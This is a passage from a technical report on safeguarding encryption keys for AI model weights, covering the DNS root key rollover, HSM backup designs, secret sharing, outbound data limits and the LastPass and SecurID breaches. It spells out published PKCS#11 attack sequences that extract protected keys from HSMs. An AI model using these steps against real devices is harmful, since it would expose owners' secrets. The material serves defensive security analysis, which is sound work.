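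ICANN keeps the private key at two sites, one on each coast of the United States. IANA, its department for internet identifiers, usually holds four signing ceremonies a year, according to its *Root KSK Ceremonies*. In a typical ceremony, the KSK signs a set of zone signing keys, which handle the routine signing of the root zone for the next three months. Each site has seven crypto officers, and any three can authorise use of its HSMs. Another seven people hold shares of the recovery key, and five of them must take part in a recovery.

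The replacement in 2015 was fairly simple because ICANN bought a newer model from the same vendor. ICANN said at the time that the new model, the Keyper Plus, could import the root key from the older devices. ICANN introduced the new HSMs on the east coast in April and on the west coast in August. The KSK stayed the same, so resolvers did not have to change anything.

In April 2023, IANA learned that the manufacturer of its Keyper HSMs would stop making them and had no successor product. IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) explained that the Keypers could not transfer a private key to another vendor's HSM, so the key could be used only as long as the Keypers lasted.

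IANA generated a new KSK that month as planned, since cancelling would have limited its options. By July, according to IANA's *Update on Hardware Security Modules and Rollover Plans for the Root Zone*, it already expected to abandon this key, KSK-2023, but it kept the key in case the search for a new vendor took too long. It expected to abandon KSK-2023 because the key would have outlived the supported lifetime of the hardware that held it (Wessels and Arends, 2026, *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*). IANA also bought more Keypers, because the KSK then in use, KSK-2017, would need working HSMs until its replacement took over.

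### What changed with the new HSMs

ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) describes how IANA chose the Thales Luna USB HSM 7 over a Utimaco device. Both were suitable, but the Luna had a built-in display, which makes its operation easier for witnesses to follow, and backed up its keys to a dedicated HSM. Its backups go only to Luna Backup HSMs, which IANA keeps in the same safe as its other equipment. IANA planned to restore the new key from a backup onto the HSMs at its second site, so it would use the same export path for disaster recovery and for copying the key to a new site.

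Changing vendors weakened one separation between the sites. The Keyper had separate keys for authorising operations and encrypting backups, whereas the Luna uses one domain key for both. As a result, officers' credentials on the two coasts are identical. ICANN considered this acceptable because each officer also has a key to a safety deposit box at only one site.

IANA also accepted a lower level of physical protection. The Keyper met Level 4, the highest level of the US government's FIPS 140-2 standard, while IANA chose the Luna expecting it to be certified to Level 3 of the newer FIPS 140-3. In IANA's view, the main difference is that a Level 4 device actively monitors for tampering and erases its keys if someone breaks in, even when switched off. This requires constant power, so a failed battery can disable the device. IANA said it would respond the same way at either level if intruders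 gained physical access to its HSMs.

This reasoning is sounder for the root key, which IANA can replace after a theft, than it would be for model weights. Nobody can revoke stolen weights, so it is much more important to erase the weight key before a thief can reach it.

### Replacing a key instead of moving it

Because IANA could not move KSK-2017 to the new HSMs, it generated a different key inside them and allowed time for systems across the internet to accept it, a process called a rollover. The dates come from IANA's list of ceremonies and its *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*.

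| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | IANA generates KSK-2024 in Luna HSMs on the east coast |
| 17 July 2024 | IANA imports it into Luna HSMs on the west coast |
| 11 January 2025 | The public half appears in the root zone |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that update automatically should begin to trust it |
| 11 October 2026 | KSK-2024 takes over signing from KSK-2017 |
| 11 January 2027 (planned) | IANA revokes KSK-2017 |
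| 22 March 2027 (planned) | IANA removes KSK-2017 from the root zone |

During the overlap, the old key signs a list of keys that includes the new public key. A resolver that updates automatically already trusts the old key, so it adds the new key to its own trusted keys once that key has stayed on the list for 30 days. The private half of KSK-2017 never has to leave the Keypers, so there is no export path between the two vendors' devices for an attacker to exploit.

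But a rollover is slow because the new public key has to reach resolvers that IANA does not control. Three and a half years passed between the manufacturer's withdrawal and the switch. IANA postponed the first rollover, planned for October 2017, by a year because early data suggested that some resolvers did not have the new key. Wessels and Arends report that in the second rollover, adoption of KSK-2024 took about 500 days after publication to exceed 95% among resolvers that report their trusted keys.

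The switch on 11 October 2026 seems to have gone well. ICANN announced on 15 October that it had completed the switch as planned and was assessing reports that some systems were affected, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, an article in the German trade newsletter Domain Brief, found no major disruption but described two isolated problems. An administrator reported failed lookups and stuck email on servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older, and the owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware had only the old key.

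Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still had the original key from 2010, although IANA revoked it in 2019. Destroying the old private key after a rollover is therefore still worthwhile. IANA deleted the 2010 key from its HSMs at two ceremonies in 2019 and plans to begin deleting KSK-2017 in April 2027.

Keys with a shorter life are easier to replace. Verisign, which operates the zone signing key, also had to replace its Keyper HSMs. *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* (Wessels, 2025) announced that Verisign would begin signing with a Thales HSM on 1 July 2025 and had prepared a way to reverse the change. Resolvers learn each new zone signing key from the root zone, so their stored keys didn't need updating. IANA now aims to replace the KSK about every three years. It plans to generate the next one in April 2027, at a ceremony that will also introduce six new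 HSMs.

The owner of sealed weights could replace the weight key in a similar way, but would have to finish before the last HSM compatible with the old key failed. An approved machine would obtain the old key, decrypt the weights, and encrypt them again under a new key generated in another vendor's HSM. At an assumed one gigabyte per second, this would take about 33 minutes for a two-terabyte file, and nobody outside the organisation would have to update anything. However, it would still create an export path, because the weights have to pass through a machine that can use both keys.

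The following table compares the designs.

| Design | Which devices can accept the key | Who approves | Dependence on the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, Cloning Mode | Luna HSMs with a domain in common | A Crypto Officer with credentials on both partitions, or a quorum if the owner requires one | High: only Thales makes compatible devices |
| Luna, Key Export Mode | Any device that can use the wrapping key | An administrator enables the mode; an authorised user exports the key | Lower: the key can leave Thales hardware |
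| Luna, No Backup Mode | None | Nobody can approve a copy | Total: the key lasts only as long as the device |
| YubiHSM 2 | Any YubiHSM 2 with the wrapping key, and probably ordinary software | A user with export permission; custodians if the owner splits the wrapping key | Moderate: a normal restore needs another YubiHSM 2 |
| AWS CloudHSM backup | AWS HSMs from the same manufacturer, in the customer's account | An administrator of the cloud account | Very high: AWS holds both the backups and the HSMs |
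| Rollover of the DNS root key | None: new HSMs generate a new key | ICANN, with crypto officers and recovery shareholders present | Low: the owner can change vendors, but resolvers must accept the new key |

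## How have permitted export and backup paths leaked secrets?

Attackers have combined legitimate HSM commands to turn a wrapped key into a readable one, and have stolen backups together with the keys that decrypt them. Researchers understand the command attacks better than the thefts because they can reproduce them on real devices and prove that some designs prevent them.

### An attack made of two legitimate commands

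Most HSMs and smart cards are used through PKCS#11, a standard interface that RSA Security defined in 1994. An application refers to a key by a label called a handle and has the device encrypt, decrypt, sign or wrap with it, so the application never works with the key's value. Each key has attributes, settings that control its use. Under the standard, a key marked sensitive can't leave the device in plaintext, and a key marked unextractable can't leave even in wrapped form.

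Clulow (2003), in *On the Security of PKCS #11*, showed that an attacker can read a sensitive key if the device lets one key both wrap other keys and decrypt data. Suppose an HSM holds a sensitive key *K* and a wrapping key *M* that can also decrypt:

1. The attacker takes over an application that is logged in to the HSM. The attacker can now send commands but cannot read *K* or *M*.
2. The attacker asks the HSM to wrap *K* under *M*, and receives *T* = Wrap(*M*, *K*).
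3. The attacker asks the HSM to decrypt *T* with *M*, as if *T* were an ordinary message. The HSM returns Dec(*M*, *T*) = *K* in plaintext.

Both commands are legitimate. Wrapping a key uses the same calculation as encrypting a message, and nothing in *T* marks it as a key, so the HSM lets the application read the result of step 3 as ordinary data. The attack needs no flaw in the cipher and no physical access. A dishonest security officer (PKCS#11's term for the administrator) could also carry it out by resetting a user's PIN and logging in as that user, since the standard does not require a second person to approve the change.

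Forbidding any single key from both wrapping and decrypting is not enough. PKCS#11 lets applications set each attribute independently, and some devices let them change the attributes later or while copying a key. Even a device that blocks such changes is vulnerable, because a wrapped key contains no record of its attributes. The attacker can export *M* under another key and import it twice, once as a key that only wraps and once as a key that only decrypts. Each copy has only one role, but both have the same value, so the attacker can wrap *K* with one and decrypt the result with the other.

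### Planted keys and short keys

Some of Clulow's attacks don't need a key with two roles. PKCS#11 lets an application wrap a secret key under a public key, and anyone can create a public key. The attacker generates an RSA key pair on a laptop, loads the public half (*e*, *n*) into the HSM and has the HSM wrap *K* under it. With the simplest form of RSA, the HSM returns *T* = *K*<sup>*e*</sup> mod *n*. The attacker then uses the private exponent *d* to compute *T*<sup>*d*</sup> mod *n* = *K*. Clulow points out that this attack recovers every exportable key on the device.

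An attacker can also plant a wrapping key. The attacker encrypts a key of their choosing with a public key whose private half is in the HSM, then has the HSM import it. The HSM cannot verify who made the wrapped key. It will then wrap *K* under a key the attacker already knows.

Other attacks depend on short keys. The interface allowed a long key to be exported encrypted under a shorter one, so an attacker only had to guess the shorter key. It also allowed an attacker to export a double-length key for DES, an older cipher, and import its two 56-bit halves as separate keys. The attacker could then guess each half separately, which takes at most 2 × 2<sup>56</sup> = 2<sup>57</sup> trials instead of up to 2<sup>112</sup>.

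One attack works even on unextractable keys. A PKCS#11 command XORs a key with data the caller chooses and stores the result as a new key. An attacker can use this to make 2<sup>16</sup> known variations of a DES key, encrypt the same message with each, and then search for a key that produces any of the results. Finding any one of the variations reveals the original, so the average search falls from 2<sup>55</sup> trials to 2<sup>39</sup>. Clulow cites a search machine, built from a card costing about $1,000, that could make 2<sup>39</sup> trials in 22 hours. At that speed, 2<sup>55</sup> trials would take about 164 years.

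This search would not find a 256-bit weight key, because it would still need about 2<sup>239</sup> trials. But PKCS#11 also has a command that makes a short key from selected bits of a longer one. If a device offered this command for an extractable weight key, an attacker could find the key in seven pieces of at most 40 bits each. Clulow doubted that either command belonged in the interface. An owner who checks only the backup commands could miss a leak through other commands.

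### Tests on commercial tokens

An interface like this is hard to check by hand because commands that are harmless alone may be dangerous in combination. Researchers therefore describe the device as a set of rules and use a model checker, a program that explores possible command sequences, to look for one that reveals a protected key. Early work of this kind found new attacks and proved that some restricted configurations were safe within the model. It also covered extensions that manufacturers had added to fix the standard. Some manufacturers had prevented a key from having both wrapping and decryption roles at once, but according to *How to wrap it up*, a later proposal for repairing PKCS#11, attackers could still extract keys from such devices.

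Bortolozzo, Centenaro, Focardi and colleagues (2010), in *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens*, tested whether these attacks worked on commercial products. Their program, Tookan, sends commands to a token (a small device such as a smart card or USB key) to find out what it supports, builds a model of it and passes the model to a model checker. If the checker finds an attack, Tookan tries it on the token, so a vulnerable result means the attack worked on the real device.

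Of 17 tokens, 9 were vulnerable, and the other 8 had severely restricted functionality. In a talk the next year, co-author Steel (2011) updated the figures to 10 vulnerable tokens out of 18, with the other 8 restricted. The flaws listed by Secgroup, the research group behind Tookan, include one that lets an application make a protected key nonsensitive or extractable.

No token in either count was both fully functional and resistant to the attacks. This is a problem for backup because a manufacturer can make a token safe by leaving out the commands that move keys, but owners need those commands to make backups. However, the tests are more than fifteen years old and covered tokens and smart cards, not the large HSMs that would protect a weight key, so we cannot use them to estimate how many current HSMs are vulnerable.

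### Repairing the wrapped key

Focardi and colleagues also built a secure configuration into a software simulator of a token, without adding new cryptography to the standard. But such configurations are restrictive. *How to wrap it up* compares the two most capable ones that researchers had proved secure. One allows only keys with a single role to leave the device. The other allows two roles, but an imported key can do less than the original, so a key restored from backup might no longer do its job.

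Later versions of PKCS#11 added templates that restrict which keys a wrapping key can export and what attributes an imported key receives. They also let an administrator require that a key be exported only under wrapping keys marked as trusted, which stops an attacker from supplying their own. These restrictions are still needed because the wrapped key carries no reliable record of what the original was allowed to do.

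Authenticated encryption solves this problem. It adds a short tag, computed with the secret key, that reveals any change to the ciphertext or to a label attached to it. If the label contains the key's attributes, the receiving HSM can restore them exactly and reject a wrapped key that someone has altered. PKCS#11 version 2.40 added two methods of this type in 2015, but it let the application choose the initialisation vector (IV), a number that must be different for every encryption under the same key. This opened another attack:

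1. The attacker asks the HSM to wrap *K* with a chosen IV. From the wrapping key and the IV, the HSM computes a stream of bits *S*, and it returns *C* = *K* ⊕ *S*, where ⊕ means XOR.
2. The attacker asks the HSM to encrypt *C* as ordinary data with the same wrapping key and IV. The HSM computes the same *S* and returns *C* ⊕ *S* = *K*.

Encrypting a second time with the same IV undoes the first encryption, so the attacker doesn't need permission to decrypt. The HSM therefore has to choose the IV itself. Several HSMs may hold copies of the same wrapping key, so no two HSMs can ever use the same IV with it. *How to wrap it up* proposes joining a unique device number to a counter that increases with each encryption. With a 64-bit counter, an HSM making 10 million encryptions a second would take about 60,000 years to repeat a value.

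Disaster recovery could break this scheme. If an owner restored an HSM from a complete image that included its device number and an old counter, the restored device would reuse IVs. A backup system would need to keep the counter out of the image or give each restored device a new number.

The proposal also assigns level 1 to ordinary data, level 2 to keys that encrypt data, and level 3 or higher to wrapping keys. A wrapping key can wrap only keys of a lower level, and each key's authenticated label includes its level and handle. The decryption command accepts only ciphertexts labelled as level 1, so it rejects every wrapped key. The design also forbids wrapping under public keys, because an attacker could use such wrapping to plant a key.

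A program called Tamarin checked the proof in about four minutes. The proof assumes that the attacker controls every computer connected to the HSMs. It shows that no key created on an HSM leaks to the attacker and that every key keeps its level and handle wherever it goes. The proof covers an idealised description of the devices, so a programming error in a real HSM could still expose keys. It also assumes that an administrator installs the first shared key safely on genuine devices.

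### When export keeps a secret inside

The attacks and repairs suggest a general test for an export path. Suppose a secret is created inside an approved device. It stays inside the approved set, however often the owner exports it, if four conditions hold:

1. Every wrapping key is itself confined to the approved set.
2. The secret's attributes travel with it in authenticated form, so that nobody can change them unnoticed.
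3. No key has conflicting roles, so no device will open a wrapped secret as ordinary data.
4. Nobody can admit a false device, meaning one that appears to be approved but does not enforce the rules.

The argument is an induction on the number of exports. Before the first export, the only readable copy is inside an approved device. Suppose that after *n* exports, all readable copies are inside approved devices. The next export creates a wrapped copy, which nobody outside the approved set can open (condition 1). No approved device will decrypt it and give the result to an application (condition 3), so a device can only import it. The imported copy keeps its ban on plaintext export (condition 2), and the importing device enforces that ban (condition 4). All readable copies are therefore still inside approved devices after *n* + 1 exports, and by induction after any number of exports.

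Wrapping keys are also secrets, and the same argument applies to them if they move only when wrapped by other confined keys. But the chain has to end with a key that did not arrive wrapped. In a Luna cloning domain, the domain secret has this role, and administrators install it themselves. In Yubico's backup example, the administrator saves the wrapping key on an ordinary computer, so condition 1 fails before the first export.

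| Attack | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Wrapping a key and then decrypting it with the same wrapping key | 3: the wrapping key has two roles |
| Importing a wrapping key twice with different attributes | 2: the attributes do not travel with the key |
| Wrapping under the attacker's public key | 1: the matching private key is outside the set |
| Planting a wrapping key that the attacker chose | 1: the attacker knows the wrapping key |
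| Exporting a long key under a short one | 1, once the attacker has guessed the short key |
| Encrypting a wrapped key again with the same IV | 3: encryption also works as decryption |
| Making variations of an unextractable key | None: the key is never exported |

The last attack falls outside the argument, which assumes that ciphers are strong and that commands unrelated to export reveal nothing about the secret. Import commands can violate the second assumption too. If an HSM's error messages depend on the contents of a damaged wrapped key, an attacker can submit many altered versions and gradually work out the contents from the replies.

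For sealed weights, the conditions apply to accelerators and their host servers as well as to HSMs. Condition 4 must also exclude machines that can forge an attestation.

### The LastPass backup

LastPass stores customers' passwords in encrypted vaults. In 2022, an attacker stole a disaster-recovery copy of its database. The company ran its live systems in its own data centres but kept the backup in Amazon's cloud storage. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reconstructed the theft in detail in its *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025).

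The protection resembled the envelope encryption described earlier for weights. One key encrypted the backup, and LastPass kept that key in encrypted form in a source code repository. The decryption key for it was in the work password vaults of four senior employees. Anyone downloading the backup also needed a separate access key for the cloud storage. A thief therefore needed all three keys. The theft went as follows:

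1. In August 2022, an attacker compromised a software developer's work laptop and copied 14 of about 200 code repositories. They contained the encrypted backup key. LastPass noticed the intrusion after an alert on 11 August.
2. On 12 August, an attacker broke into the home computer of one of the four senior employees through an old version of Plex, a media streaming program. A keylogger recorded the employee's master password, and a stolen browser cookie got around the second login step.
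3. The attacker opened the employee's work vault and took the decryption key and the cloud access key.
4. Between 19 August and 22 September, the attacker copied the backup.

The ICO notes that different people may have carried out the two intrusions. LastPass replaced its cloud access keys between 16 and 18 August, but the attacker exported the contents of the work vault on 20 August. LastPass did not consider the encrypted backup key at risk because the decryption key was stored elsewhere. Replacing the backup key and re-encrypting the backup before 19 August would have defeated the theft.

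LastPass's arrangement broke condition 1. The key that decrypted the backup key was readable on any computer where one of four employees logged in to their vault, including a home computer running a media server. An HSM would have prevented the attacker from copying that key. But an attacker with the employee's credentials might still have been able to use the HSM to decrypt the backup key, so the owner would also need to limit who can approve a restore.

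Customers' passwords had a second layer of protection, because each customer's device encrypted the vault with a key derived from a master password that LastPass never received. The stolen vaults were therefore mostly unreadable, although the website addresses saved in them were not encrypted this way. The backup also held readable names, addresses and other account details. The ICO found no evidence that the thief had read encrypted vault contents, and its case summary, *LastPass UK Ltd* (2025), describes the most sensitive data as encrypted at all times. However, TechRadar's *ICO levies £1.2 million fine against LastPass* reports that researchers have linked a string of six-figure cryptocurrency thefts to the breach.

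These findings can both be true, because someone with a stolen vault can guess its master password offline for years without LastPass seeing any attempt. LastPass has since raised its default number of hashing rounds from 100,100 to 600,000, which makes each guess slower, but this doesn't protect copies already stolen. A randomly generated 256-bit weight key cannot feasibly be guessed, so a second layer of encryption would protect weights well if no person or system handled both layers' keys.

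The ICO fined LastPass £1,228,283 in November 2025, less than half of the £2,696,745 it had proposed in May. The breach exposed the personal data of 1,631,410 UK customers. The fine was for letting employees open work vaults on personal devices and link their work and personal accounts under one master password. LastPass banned linking in May 2023 and finished giving every employee a company mobile device at the end of 2024.

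Chris Linnell, a data privacy consultant quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Fines LastPass £1.2m After 2022 Breach*, lists backups among the systems that attackers often target. Monitoring of LastPass's backup also failed. Cloud alerts on 15 and 22 October went to a mailing list made up almost entirely of staff from a sister company, and LastPass's security team did not learn of them until 2 November. The thief had finished copying the backup more than a month before that date.

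### The SecurID seeds

The SecurID breach of 2011 raised the possibility that the maker of a device holds copies of the secrets inside it. RSA Security sold SecurID tokens, which display a changing code that employees enter when they log in. The token computes each code from a secret seed, and the customer's server checks the code using its own copy of the seed. Sophos explained that anyone who obtained a seed might be able to duplicate the token's codes.

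In March 2011, RSA told customers that attackers had extracted "certain information" about SecurID from its systems. In *Required Actions for SecurID Installations*, RSA said it was confident that the information would not enable a successful direct attack on customers, but warned that it could weaken SecurID as part of a broader attack. On 2 June, RSA confirmed that someone had used the information in an attempted attack on Lockheed Martin, a US defence contractor, according to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011).

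eWEEK's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack* reported that RSA's chairman then said the company was ready to replace tokens for "virtually every customer we have". At an analyst's estimate of $1.30 per token, replacing all of the roughly 40 million tokens in use would cost about $52 million. Replacing hardware would not help an owner whose weights had been stolen.

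RSA had still not fully explained what the attackers took. Dark Reading's *Schwartz On Security* reported that many people suspected they took the seeds, but that a thief would also need to know which token belonged to which user. The 2011 accounts also don't establish whether RSA kept seeds so that customers could recover them. *The RSA SecurID Problem*, a blog post from March 2011, raised this as a question, since a customer who lost its seed database would lock out all its users and a vendor might therefore offer to hold backup copies. It called this tempting but a serious risk to confidentiality.

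A vendor may also have the seeds for reasons other than a recovery service. Most vendors load seeds into tokens at the factory, according to ITPro's *Seeds of doubt*, and vendors, customers and others may then hold copies. The blog post also raised the possibility that RSA calculated token keys from a master secret. If so, a thief with that secret could endanger every token made until RSA changed it.

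The induction assumes that the secret starts out only inside an approved device, so a copy left at the factory would invalidate it from the start. Careful export rules cannot protect a secret that has already been copied elsewhere. Owners of sealed weights would have to ask whether the manufacturer of their HSMs and accelerators kept a copy of any secret, and whether any plaintext weights are left over from training.

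### Failures that nobody reports

Neither the LastPass case nor the RSA case involved a backup from one HSM to another, so they cannot show how often well-run HSM backups fail. Public records are unlikely to show this either. LastPass had to report a breach of personal data, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from the regulator's inquiry. RSA said in its *Open Letter* that it did not believe the attackers had taken personal information, but it had customers to warn, and its parent company filed the letter with the US securities regulator.

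An organisation that loses control of an internal HSM key may have no breach of personal data to report and no customers who need new tokens. It may not know about the loss, since copying a wrapped key leaves the original in place and the thief can open the copy later on a machine the owner never sees. Thefts of badly protected backups are also easier to discover and more likely to reach the news, so the lack of well-known thefts from HSM backups is weak evidence of whether those backups are safe or unsafe.

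### Adding an export path later

A firmware update can also add an export path after the secret is inside the device. Firmware is the low-level software that enforces an HSM's or accelerator's rules, such as the ban on plaintext export. These devices normally accept an update only if it carries the manufacturer's digital signature. Anyone who can get an update signed could therefore write one that adds a command to export secrets, and existing devices would accept it. That includes the manufacturer, a thief who has stolen the signing key, and a government that can compel the manufacturer to sign.

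Manufacturers change export features through updates for ordinary reasons. For example, Thales firmware that allowed several cloning domains per partition let administrators clone keys to a wider set of devices, although the keys stayed within Luna HSMs.

Attestation gives only partial protection. If an owner's policy lists approved firmware versions, other devices can refuse to send secrets to a device running an unknown version. But that check happens when a secret is sent, so a device that already holds the weight key could still expose it after a firmware update. The device could prevent this by erasing its secrets before installing new firmware. The owner would then examine the new version and restore the secrets from another device, so every security update would require a working backup.

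An owner could instead require a quorum of its own staff to approve each update, in addition to the manufacturer's signature. The manufacturer then couldn't add an export path alone, provided the hardware enforced the staff's approval and the staff could tell what each update did. Refusing all updates would keep out new export commands, but it would leave known flaws unfixed, including flaws in the device's existing export commands.

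## How could sealed weights be backed up and restored after a data centre is lost?

Envelope encryption lets an owner back up sealed weights without keeping a readable copy anywhere. The encrypted file can be stored on ordinary disks at several sites, while the owner keeps the key in hardware security modules (HSMs) or splits it among several people.

### Making the backup and restoring it

Consider a model with 1.05 trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each, which fills 1.05 terabytes (TB). A backup that survives the loss of a data centre could work as follows:

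1. An HSM at another site generates a backup key *B*, which is separate from the weight key that the data centre uses every day. It releases *B* to an approved machine in the data centre.
2. That machine encrypts the weights under *B* in blocks, adds an authentication tag to each block and erases its copy of *B*. At an assumed one gigabyte per second, this takes about 18 minutes.
3. The owner copies the ciphertext to at least three distant sites, along with a signed list of the blocks' hashes.
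4. The HSM clones *B* to an HSM at a further site. It also splits *B* into shares for five custodians, in case every HSM fails. It does the splitting internally, so that no ordinary computer handles the whole key.
5. After a disaster, a replacement site fetches the ciphertext and checks it against the hashes.
6. An HSM, or a quorum of custodians, releases *B* to machines there that pass attestation, and those machines decrypt the weights.

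The owner can test most of this procedure without creating plaintext weights at a second site. The storage sites can check the whole ciphertext against the hashes without any key, and an HSM can confirm that it still has the right key by decrypting one block. Only a full rehearsal would test step 6.

Fetching the file over a 10 Gbit/s link takes 14 minutes, but gathering custodians could take a day or more, and that delay might matter a great deal. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk on protecting data centres, considers sabotage when AI systems do much of the research that improves them. A developer hit then might have only days, weeks or months to recover before it permanently fell behind, and nobody knows which. An owner would therefore probably use the HSMs for an ordinary restore and the custodians as a last resort.

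A thief who takes only the ciphertext gains very little. RAND asks for encryption of at least 256 bits on stored weights even at Security Level 2, the second-lowest of its five levels. Guessing a 256-bit key takes 2<sup>255</sup> trials on average, or about 10<sup>51</sup> years at a billion billion trials a second. The thief would still learn the file's size, which suggests the number of parameters, and could delete or damage the copy if the storage allowed it.

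### Splitting a key and splitting a file

Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, published the standard method of splitting a secret in 1979. In a 3-of-5 scheme, any three shares rebuild the secret and any two reveal nothing about it. The owner picks a prime *p* larger than the secret *s* and two random numbers *u* and *v*, and forms the parabola

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ux* + *vx*² (mod *p*).

Custodian number *i* receives *f*(*i*). Three points determine a parabola, so any three custodians can work out *f*(0), which is *s*.

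For example, with *p* = 17, *s* = 7, *u* = 1 and *v* = 3, the five shares are 11, 4, 3, 8 and 2. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 recover the secret by computing 3 × 11 − 3 × 4 + 3 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17. Custodians 1 and 2 alone learn nothing about the secret, because for each of the 17 possible secrets, exactly one value of the third share is consistent with their shares. A real scheme for a 256-bit key uses a prime larger than 2<sup>256</sup>, and each share is about as long as the key.

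An owner could also split the weights themselves this way, but each share would be as large as the file, so the five would take up 5.25 TB. Hugo Krawczyk's 1993 method needs a third of that:

1. The owner encrypts the file and cuts the ciphertext into three equal parts.
2. The owner uses the three parts in place of *s*, *u* and *v*, piece by piece, and computes five fragments. Any three fragments rebuild the ciphertext. Each is 0.35 TB, because all three numbers now carry data and none is random padding.
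3. The owner splits the key by Shamir's method and stores one key share with each fragment.

| Method | Total stored | Sites the owner can lose | What a thief gets from two sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir's method on the whole file | 5.25 TB | Any 2 of 5 | Nothing, even with unlimited computing power |
| Krawczyk's method | 1.75 TB plus five small key shares | Any 2 of 5 | Two thirds of the ciphertext, and nothing about the key |
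| Full copies of the ciphertext, key kept elsewhere | 3.15 TB | Any 2 of 3 | All of the ciphertext |

Krawczyk's method is only as secure as its cipher, whereas Shamir's doesn't rely on one. This matters little to an owner who already relies on the same cipher for every other stored copy. The disk space that Krawczyk's method saves is also minor, but its smaller total matters when data leaves the data centre slowly. At 1 Mbit/s, its 1.75 TB takes 162 days to send, compared with 486 days for Shamir's 5.25 TB.

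### How many shares can go missing?

Suppose each share is lost with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. A 3-of-5 scheme fails if three or more shares disappear, which has a probability of

10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

A 3-of-3 scheme fails if any share is lost, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%, nearly three times the risk of keeping the key in one place. The table also shows the chance of theft, under the equally arbitrary assumption that a thief has a 5% chance of getting each share. One of the schemes in the table is the 5-of-7 rule that protects the recovery key for the internet's root key.

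| Scheme | Chance that the owner loses the key | Chance that a thief can rebuild it |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 5% | 5% |
| 3-of-3 | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.4% | 0.0006% |

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) could not compute the result of its election because one of three trustees, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his private key. Schneier quotes the association's explanation in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Each trustee held part of the key needed to decrypt the votes, and the voting system required all three parts (a 3-of-3 scheme) so that no two trustees could collude. In its announcement, which a mailing list carried under the title *When your security is too secure*, the association called this "a fatal technical problem".

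According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers seem to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reports that the IACR decided to switch to a 2-of-3 scheme and that Yung resigned as trustee. Based on the figures above, the switch cuts the risk of loss by a factor of 20 but makes it 58 times as likely that someone can gather enough shares to decrypt the votes. The IACR could recover from its loss easily by starting a new election.

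These percentages understate the risk of loss if the shares have a common weakness. If all five custodians use the same model of token, and there is a 1% chance that a fault destroys every token of that model, the risk of loss in a 3-of-5 scheme rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Adding more custodians with the same token would hardly reduce that risk.

The shares also need regular checks. If 5% of them disappear each year and nobody checks for five years, the risk of losing the key reaches 8%. Checking every year and replacing any missing shares reduces that five-year risk to about 0.6%. To replace a share, three custodians have to take part in a new split, ideally inside an HSM. They should then destroy the old shares, since any three of those would still rebuild the key.

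RAND's requirements for SL5, its highest security level, are hard to reconcile with any of this. They include an "irrecoverable key policy", which forbids any alternative way to retrieve a key, so losing the key means losing the data forever. They also put security well above availability, so staff may not break a security rule even to restore a failed system. A quorum might satisfy the policy if it were the only way to use the key, since it would then not be an alternative. Keeping *B* in an HSM and also splitting it among custodians looks more like the kind of alternative that RAND wants to exclude. An owner who followed the policy strictly would need to keep the model running at a second site, because there would be no backup key with which to restore it.

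### Limits on outbound data

Step 3 sends more than a terabyte out of the data centre, and some of the strongest proposed defences against theft are meant to prevent such large transfers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains the principle behind limits on outbound data. If only 10 gigabytes (GB) leave a data centre, a thief cannot steal more than 10 GB, whatever method they use. Weights are much larger than the text a model produces, so a suitable limit could let the answers out but not the weights.

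RAND proposes that hardware should enforce such a limit from Security Level 4 (SL4), for example a yearly total of 5% of the size of the weights. At SL5, RAND allows no more than 50 GB a month to leave the isolated network that stores the weights, counting drives and paper documents as well as network traffic.

These limits slow a backup more than a thief, because a backup has to preserve every parameter exactly, while a thief can accept a damaged copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work from 2024 which found that weights can probably be compressed to about 1 bit per parameter. In that work's threat model, the thief can repair some of the damage by training the model further after the theft. At 1 bit per parameter, the example model shrinks to 131 GB.

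| Outbound limit | Full backup, 1.05 TB | Compressed theft, 131 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 14 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 97 days | 12 days |
| 50 GB a month | 21 months | Under 3 months |
| 5% of the file a year | 20 years | 2.5 years |

An output limit that makes stealing even compressed weights take years therefore makes a network backup of the full weights take decades. RAND advises owners to assume that a thief needs only 4 bits per parameter, and to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. It also warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities in models that use only some of their parameters for each answer. Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered output limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

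Future limits on outgoing data may be stricter. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* finds that text compresses far better than weights, so an owner could lower the limit without losing the model's answers. The paper suggests letting the most capable models communicate only by answering questions in a limited number of bits, while a weaker model writes the full text. The models most worth backing up would then have the least bandwidth for sending a backup.

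The limit is valuable because it works even when every other defence has failed, and exempting backups would weaken that protection. A gateway could let through only blocks whose hashes appear on a list signed by the HSM, which would stop a thief from adding other data to the backup stream, but the exemption would still depend on the gateway and on whatever produced the list. An attacker who controlled the encryption step could encrypt the weights under their own key and have the backup system deliver them.

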